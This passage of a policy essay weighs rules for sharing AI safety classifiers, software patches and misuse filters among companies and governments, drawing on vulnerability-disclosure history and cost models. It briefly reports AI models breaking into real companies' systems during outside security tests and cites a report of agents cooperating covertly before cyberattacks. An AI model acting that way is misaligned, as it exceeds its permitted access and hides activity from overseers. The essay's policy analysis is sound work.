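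A company is right to keep a classifier's details from the public, because they help attackers evade it. The case for withholding them from a few competitors that already protect similar material is weaker, though each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. A company could limit that risk by sharing a method and training examples that the recipient uses to build its own classifier. Attackers who learned to evade one company's classifier would then not automatically evade the other's.

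But companies have some weaknesses in common that none of them can see clearly alone. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems during security tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding that left the test systems connected to the internet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the companies in late July, and that they then made separate announcements over seven weeks. The main problem was one supplier's test setup, but the public at first saw several models escaping from several companies. Any company that had noticed the fault in May could have protected the other three with a short message.

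When something goes wrong at one company, the others also face consequences. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that during the Fable 5 dispute, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An attack that killed people would probably bring much harsher restrictions, even for companies with good safeguards.

Suppose two of a company's rivals each have a 10 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and the company's classifier would cut each chance to 2 percent. Sharing it would lower the chance of at least one accident from 19 percent to about 4 percent. If an accident at a rival would cost the company $400 million in lost business and new restrictions, sharing the classifier would save it about $60 million a year on average. The company should share unless it expects to lose more than that to rivals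 strengthened by the classifier. Society would gain more than the company, because the $60 million doesn't include the harm to victims that sharing would prevent.

Sharing safeguards can't protect open-weight models, because their users can remove the classifiers. Attackers refused elsewhere may turn to these models, but many lack the skill or computing power to run a leading one.

### What laws and pledges require

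After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic made promises mainly to the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to give them its new safeguards to test. It made no similar promise to competitors, although it invited them to help write the severity scale. The main laws and pledges follow the same pattern.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety give the EU's AI Office their safety plans and a report on each of their most capable models. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code encourages them to cooperate on methods for testing models but does not require them to share anything with competitors.

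California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would usually not count as an incident under either SB 53 or the EU code.

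The commitments in the White House accord of September 29, 2026, are voluntary. According to a December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

| | Regulators or government | Competitors | Public |
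|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Safety plans, model reports and serious incidents | No duty | Summaries of safety plans and model reports where needed |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents and summaries of some internal risk assessments | No duty | Safety plans and reports on new models |
| White House accord | Pledges to the White House to set up safety teams and outside audits | No duty in the steps announced for December and January | No duty in those steps |

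The public may learn little from the American government's work on AI risks either. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for testing advanced AI but decided not to publish it.

Regulators could pass a warning from one company to the others, but they would often hear of a jailbreak only after it had done harm. Requiring earlier reports might backfire. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with one another if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to the government. The argument is self-interested, coming from an industry group, but plausible, since a company's lawyers would want to review each message first. A law could avoid the problem by basing the duty on what a company knows about its own model, so that the company would gain nothing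 by withholding a warning from competitors.

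## Rules for disclosing AI defenses

Current laws require AI companies to tell governments about some dangers, but don't require anyone to share a working defense. A rule requiring that would have to specify which defenses it covers, whether sharing is the default, who decides on exceptions and what they must consider. It would also need a deadline, an order in which recipients get the defense, a schedule for reviewing refusals to share and some public reporting. Most existing designs come from attempts to reform the VEP, which deals with flaws, and a few newer ones deal with AI.

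### Putting the VEP into law

Schwartz and Knake, both former White House cybersecurity officials, wrote in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) that the VEP was working well but could easily lapse again. The process was only an agreement among agencies, so an agency that ignored it faced few consequences. They wanted the president to make it binding by executive order.

They wanted agencies to keep each flaw for a shorter time, but not to end retention altogether, which they thought would amount to ending signals intelligence. An agency that gives up a flaw usually needs another to replace it, so they proposed that it start looking for a replacement as soon as it gets permission to keep the first, with extra money from Congress. AI has made replacements much cheaper to find, though this may also make agencies want to keep more flaws.

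In May 2017, five days after WannaCry struck, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act of 2017*, or PATCH Act, which would have created a review board by statute. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017).

| Part of the rule | Schwartz and Knake | PATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Flaws that agencies find or buy | Any flaw an agency obtains that is not publicly known |
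| Default | Disclose, except in defined circumstances | None stated |
| Decision-maker | The order would name one. Homeland Security would replace the NSA as secretariat. | A board chaired by Homeland Security |
| Criteria | Daniel's questions, made formal and public | Eleven considerations |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None |
| Recipients | The maker | The maker, through Homeland Security |
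| Review | Periodic, with disclosure once the agency has achieved its purpose | Periodic |
| Public reporting | Yearly totals and the average time agencies kept flaws | Yearly totals and inspectors general's reports |

The charter the Trump administration published that November included public criteria and a yearly review, but it kept the NSA as secretariat and exempted flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements. Schwartz and Knake had wanted to ban these agreements and make sellers promise not to sell the same flaw to anyone else. Their design is better because it removes the main reason for the exemption and makes criminals less likely to buy the same flaw.

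### Proposals written for AI

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts coordinated disclosure to abilities of AI models that could do serious harm but might also help defenders. AI companies and outside researchers would report such an ability to a coordinator in the US government. Before the public heard about the ability, the coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for the danger.

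In one of the paper's scenarios, a company discovers before release that its model is good at hacking and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos two years later, but it chose most of the defenders itself. In the other scenario, an open-source tool for biological design becomes better at designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool, so officials track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

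Interviewed experts repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous AI abilities are too vague. A company that doesn't know what counts may report everything to avoid liability, or report little because it doubts that legal protections will apply. Gold Eagle is now a similar clearinghouse for software flaws, which are easier to define. Even so, experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected Gold Eagle to help organizations decide what to patch first.

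*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a coalition of allied governments that would study what hostile states could do with advanced AI and develop countermeasures. Because some countermeasures would require both classified data and a company's most advanced models, a public institution would serve as an intermediary, working inside the companies while protecting their intellectual property. The coalition would start with a few allies, then involve AI producers and suppliers, and eventually serve other countries.

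Sharing a defense with gradually larger groups makes sense for a filter that attackers could study, but it makes little sense for a patch. A hospital outside the coalition runs the same software, and members lose almost nothing if the hospital is protected too.

### Which defenses to cover, and the default

A rule limited to software flaws would miss filters, screening tools and advice on protecting equipment, while one covering all safety research would have the problem of definition that O'Brien and colleagues found. A workable middle course is to cover any defense that a company already uses on its own systems or sells to customers, and any weakness it knows of in someone else's product. A company would find it harder to deny that it is running a classifier than to dispute whether an idea counts as safety research. However, promising methods would stay outside the rule until the company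 used or sold them.

The default should be to share defenses. The European think tank interface holds that governments should disclose flaws unless they have a "specific, justifiable reason" to keep them. A default is most useful when nobody is enforcing the process. In a Wired interview that Schwartz and Knake quote, Daniel said agencies were "probably" disclosing flaws by default during the years when they neglected the interagency review. He had an interest in defending the agencies, but if he was right, they kept disclosing flaws without the oversight the board was meant to provide.

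### Who decides, and by what criteria

The holder of a defense knows it best and can act fastest, but also benefits from keeping it secret. A board of agencies is slower and may also favor secrecy. Its voting members probably matter more than its chair. The PATCH Act would have made Homeland Security the chair, but four of the board's six permanent members would have been the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. Treasury, Energy and State would have joined only for matters in their own fields.

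Zelikow and colleagues argue that technical evaluators should measure risks and leave it to democratic governance to decide whether to accept them. Britain's experience supports adding an inspector, since IPCO noticed that GCHQ might not be assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret.

Holders should probably be able to share a defense without anyone's permission but need outside agreement to withhold it for more than a few weeks. Similarly, the PATCH Act would have let an agency skip its review board for flaws that were "presumptively shareable". Defenses that reveal an attack would need an exception, since a holder that publishes one by mistake can't take it back.

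The bill kept most of Daniel's questions and added three: whether an agency needed the flaw for a specific operation already under way, what risks secrecy posed to people in foreign countries, and whether the affected company had a public policy for receiving reports. The second question matters most for AI defenses, and the current charter has no separate question about harm to people abroad.

### How a deadline changes a maker's incentives

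*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the effect of disclosure deadlines. A public body decides how long to wait before publishing a flaw, and the software's maker decides when to release a patch. The maker typically takes longer than is best for society, because users suffer most of the losses while the maker pays for the repair. The public body can correct this by shortening the wait.

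Suppose a patch costs $600,000 if the maker finishes it in six weeks, and each doubling of the time halves the cost. Users lose $100,000 a week while the flaw is secret, and the maker bears a tenth of that cost because customers leave. The maker minimizes its own costs by taking about 19 weeks, but the total cost to everyone is lowest at six.

If the finder will publish the flaw at a deadline, and publication makes users' losses ten times larger, each week of delay after the deadline costs the maker $100,000 instead of $10,000. With any deadline between six and 19 weeks, the maker finishes exactly on time. With a three-week deadline, the maker still finds it cheapest to finish in six weeks, so users spend the last three exposed to a public flaw, which costs them an extra $2.7 million.

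On these figures, a 90-day deadline is helpful and a 30-day deadline is too short. But if AI cut the cost of writing the patch to a quarter, the best time would fall to three weeks, and 30 days would be reasonable. Common deadlines range from CERT/CC's 45 days to the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, but none of them can be right for every product.

Arora and colleagues also found that a longer wait does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, the public body can set a shorter deadline. But the shorter deadline can make the overall result worse, because it exposes hospitals without technicians sooner, while larger hospitals are safe.

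The model works only if the software maker can fix flaws faster by spending more money. A volunteer who maintains a code library in the evenings can't, so a shorter deadline mostly increases the danger to users unless someone also helps with the fix. Deadlines for sharing a defense are also harder to enforce. The finder of a software flaw can publish it if the maker ignores the deadline, but nobody outside a company can publish a filter that only the company has. A rule would need some other penalty, such as a fine or the loss of government contracts.

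### Recipients, review and public reporting

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, objected that the government's 30-day head start under the June 2026 executive order normalizes early notice to the government but not to defenders. OpenAI's plan for critical flaws sets a better order, because maintainers decide whom to tell next based on how many people each recipient protects. Governments should get early notice on the same basis, as operators of hospitals and networks that need protecting.

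Schwartz and Knake's proposal for reviews is stronger than a yearly check alone, because it would require an agency to disclose a flaw once the agency had achieved its goal. For AI defenses, a review every six months would match the lag between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity. Events such as a suspected theft or a rival's release of a similar tool should also trigger an immediate review.

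The average time that agencies keep flaws secret would be the most useful addition to the public figures. It would have shown whether the ten older flaws disclosed in 2023 had been secret for one year or eight. GCHQ announced in April 2016 that it had disclosed 20 flaws in the previous three months, so a spy agency can evidently publish such totals. Companies could likewise publish the date they finished each patch as well as the date they released it. The Windows XP delay became public only because a journalist read the files' metadata.

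### A test for withholding

Let *A* be the advantage that a holder expects from keeping a defense to itself for a certain period. It includes any harm avoided because attackers can't learn from the defense. Let *H* be the harm that sharing would prevent if an attacker had the means to attack during that period. Attackers may have the means already (with probability *k*), find them independently (*r*) or steal them (*s*). If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one attacker has the means is

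*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

and the holder may withhold the defense only if

*A* > *P* × *H*.

A holder may withhold a defense for a period only if the expected advantage is greater than the expected harm to the people left unprotected. If the defense prevents accidents rather than attacks, *P* is the chance of the accident.

Suppose an agency wants to keep a flaw secret for a year, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone hostile already has it, a 12.7 percent chance of rediscovery and a 5 percent chance of theft. *P* is then about 19 percent. If disclosure would prevent $100 million of damage in an attack, keeping the flaw secret costs other people $19 million on average. If AI has raised the rediscovery rate to 50 percent, the cost is $53 million. Officials may dislike putting a price on intelligence, but they can still say whether a year of this access is worth $53 million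 to them.

A shorter period lowers the chances of rediscovery and theft but not the chance that an attacker already has the means, so evidence of an attack should end most arguments for secrecy. But *P* can overstate the danger, since attackers still have to turn a discovery into a reliable attack on real systems. FTI Consulting's *Unintended Consequences* describes that gap as substantial.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related result with a game between makers, users and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for flaws with little effort, because otherwise an update reveals a flaw the hacker would probably have missed. AI has made searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

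### Three cases

The table applies the parts of a rule to three defenses, assuming in each case that a company holds the defense.

| | Flaw with a patch ready | Filter against biological misuse | Training method that makes models safer and more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Share | Share with other AI developers | Share a warning about the danger, and the method later |
| Who can approve a delay | An outside reviewer, if it lasts more than a few days | A government body with biological expertise | An outside reviewer who can see the method |
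| Deadline | Days | One to three months after the company starts using it | Six months, renewable |
| Recipients | All users at once | Developers that can keep it secure | Buyers of a license, then everyone |
| Public learns | When the company finished and released the patch | That the filter exists and who has it | That the company is withholding a method, and until when |

A maker of hospital software has finished a patch for a security flaw but wants to hold it for three months, until its next scheduled update, to save $200,000 in support costs. If there is an 8 percent chance that attackers will have the flaw by then, and the patch would prevent $30 million of damage in that case, waiting costs hospitals $2.4 million on average. The maker should release the patch now. The patch will show attackers where to look whenever it is released, so waiting doesn't avoid that risk.

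People could still disagree about briefly delaying disclosure for an intelligence operation. Schwartz and Knake think an agency may be justified in keeping a flaw secret while the flaw is its only source of information on a suspect. Someone who expects the operation to save lives might accept two more weeks of risk to hospitals, even with a patch ready. Others would answer that officials know who the suspect is but not which patients are at risk, so they will tend to undervalue the patients' safety.

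**A filter against biological misuse.** Suppose a company has a better filter than its rival for requests about biological weapons. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses the rival's model in a catastrophic attack, which would do $500 billion of damage, and the filter would halve that chance. Sharing the filter with the rival would then prevent $25 million of expected damage a year. If a possible leak and lost business would cost $8 million, the company should share it. If publishing the filter would help attackers enough to cause $40 million of expected harm, the company should not publish it. The company therefore has to apply the test separately to each group of recipients.

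The answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of an attack is one in a million, sharing is worth only $250,000, and the same test favors not sharing the filter. People who worry about rare catastrophes will want to share it anyway, as insurance. Others will object that you can justify almost any duty by assuming a large enough disaster. The test can't settle that dispute, but a government could make it less important by paying for secure sharing, so that the company loses little if the danger turns out to be small.

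**A training method that makes models safer and more capable.** A company finds a way to train AI agents that make fewer destructive mistakes and finish longer tasks. Its rival would need about six months to find an equivalent. In that time, the rival has a 3 percent chance of an accident that would cost other people $2 billion, and the method would lower that chance to 1 percent. Withholding the method therefore costs others $40 million on average but brings the company $60 million in business.

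The test favors secrecy when the company counts its full $60 million gain from the delay. Most of that gain is business taken from the rival, so society gains much less. A license could solve the problem between companies, since the rival should be willing to pay up to about $60 million to keep its customers. The inventor would then lose nothing by sharing the defense, and the public would be safer.

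If the rival is a hostile state's military, there may be no acceptable price. People who mainly fear the power of the rival's AI will want to withhold the method, while people who fear an accident more will want to share it. They may also disagree about whether the rival would use safer agents for riskier tasks. But the company or its government could at least tell the rival which failure the method prevents, because that warning adds little to anyone's power.

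### Objections

Reviewing flaws one at a time is impractical when there are thousands of them. Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Microsoft fixed roughly 972 in its September update alone, a record (Schneier, 2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing 129,000 flaws would occupy 11 full-time reviewers for a year. This volume is why Healey and Daniel want to move beyond the VEP.

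The objection defeats any rule under which a board examines every flaw, but not one under which flaws go automatically to the makers of the affected products and the board sees only those that an agency asks to keep secret. If agencies still asked to keep too many, the government could cap the total, so that an agency would have to disclose an old flaw before keeping a new one. Schwartz and Knake's plan for finding replacements would make such a cap easier to accept.

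But faster disclosure doesn't add people to write and install patches. In an abstract reposted by Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, the cybersecurity policy expert Melissa Hathaway calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair. Without such measures, a disclosure rule could leave overworked maintainers with longer lists of unpatched flaws, and the objection would still apply in that form.

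*A state that gains from secrecy should not decide what is disclosed.* Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* warns that overreacting to Mythos could give more control to the state, the one legitimate actor with a reason to use such a model to make the world less secure. This objection is still largely valid. Civilian votes, an inspector and published totals reduce the bias, but the people who can see the secret evidence mostly work for the government that benefits. This is a good reason not to let an intelligence agency decide alone or veto what companies share.

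Like the government, companies gain from secrecy, which weakens the case for leaving every disclosure decision to them. A company that finds a flaw in another maker's product usually has no reason to leave the flaw unpatched, so it should be free to report it without asking the government. But when a company wants to keep its own filter from competitors, the government may be more neutral than the company.

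These rules do not bind companies in most sharing between AI companies today, but lawmakers can change that. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to fix flaws in their products without delay, a duty that takes effect on December 11, 2027. Under separate European and British rules, managers of essential services can be personally liable for failures to control cyber risk. Lawmakers could extend such duties to warnings about jailbreaks that affect several companies.

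Courts could also pressure companies before any new law passes. Zelikow and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to publish voluntary guidance, which judges could use to decide whether a company had behaved reasonably. If the guidance included warning competitors about a shared weakness, a company that kept quiet would risk losing a lawsuit after an attack. Companies that followed the guidance could receive legal protection. This approach would take years and do little about companies that courts in the United States or Europe can't reach.

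A government can count a rival's missiles from the air, but it can't see from outside how the rival has trained an AI model or where it has deployed it. This is a serious objection to deals in which one side hands over a valuable method and the other promises to use it cautiously. Until inspectors can verify such promises, a state should share with a hostile rival only defenses that would still be worth sharing if the rival broke every promise it made. The lack of verification is no reason to withhold a patch, since a hospital in a rival country is safer with the patch whatever its government does in return.
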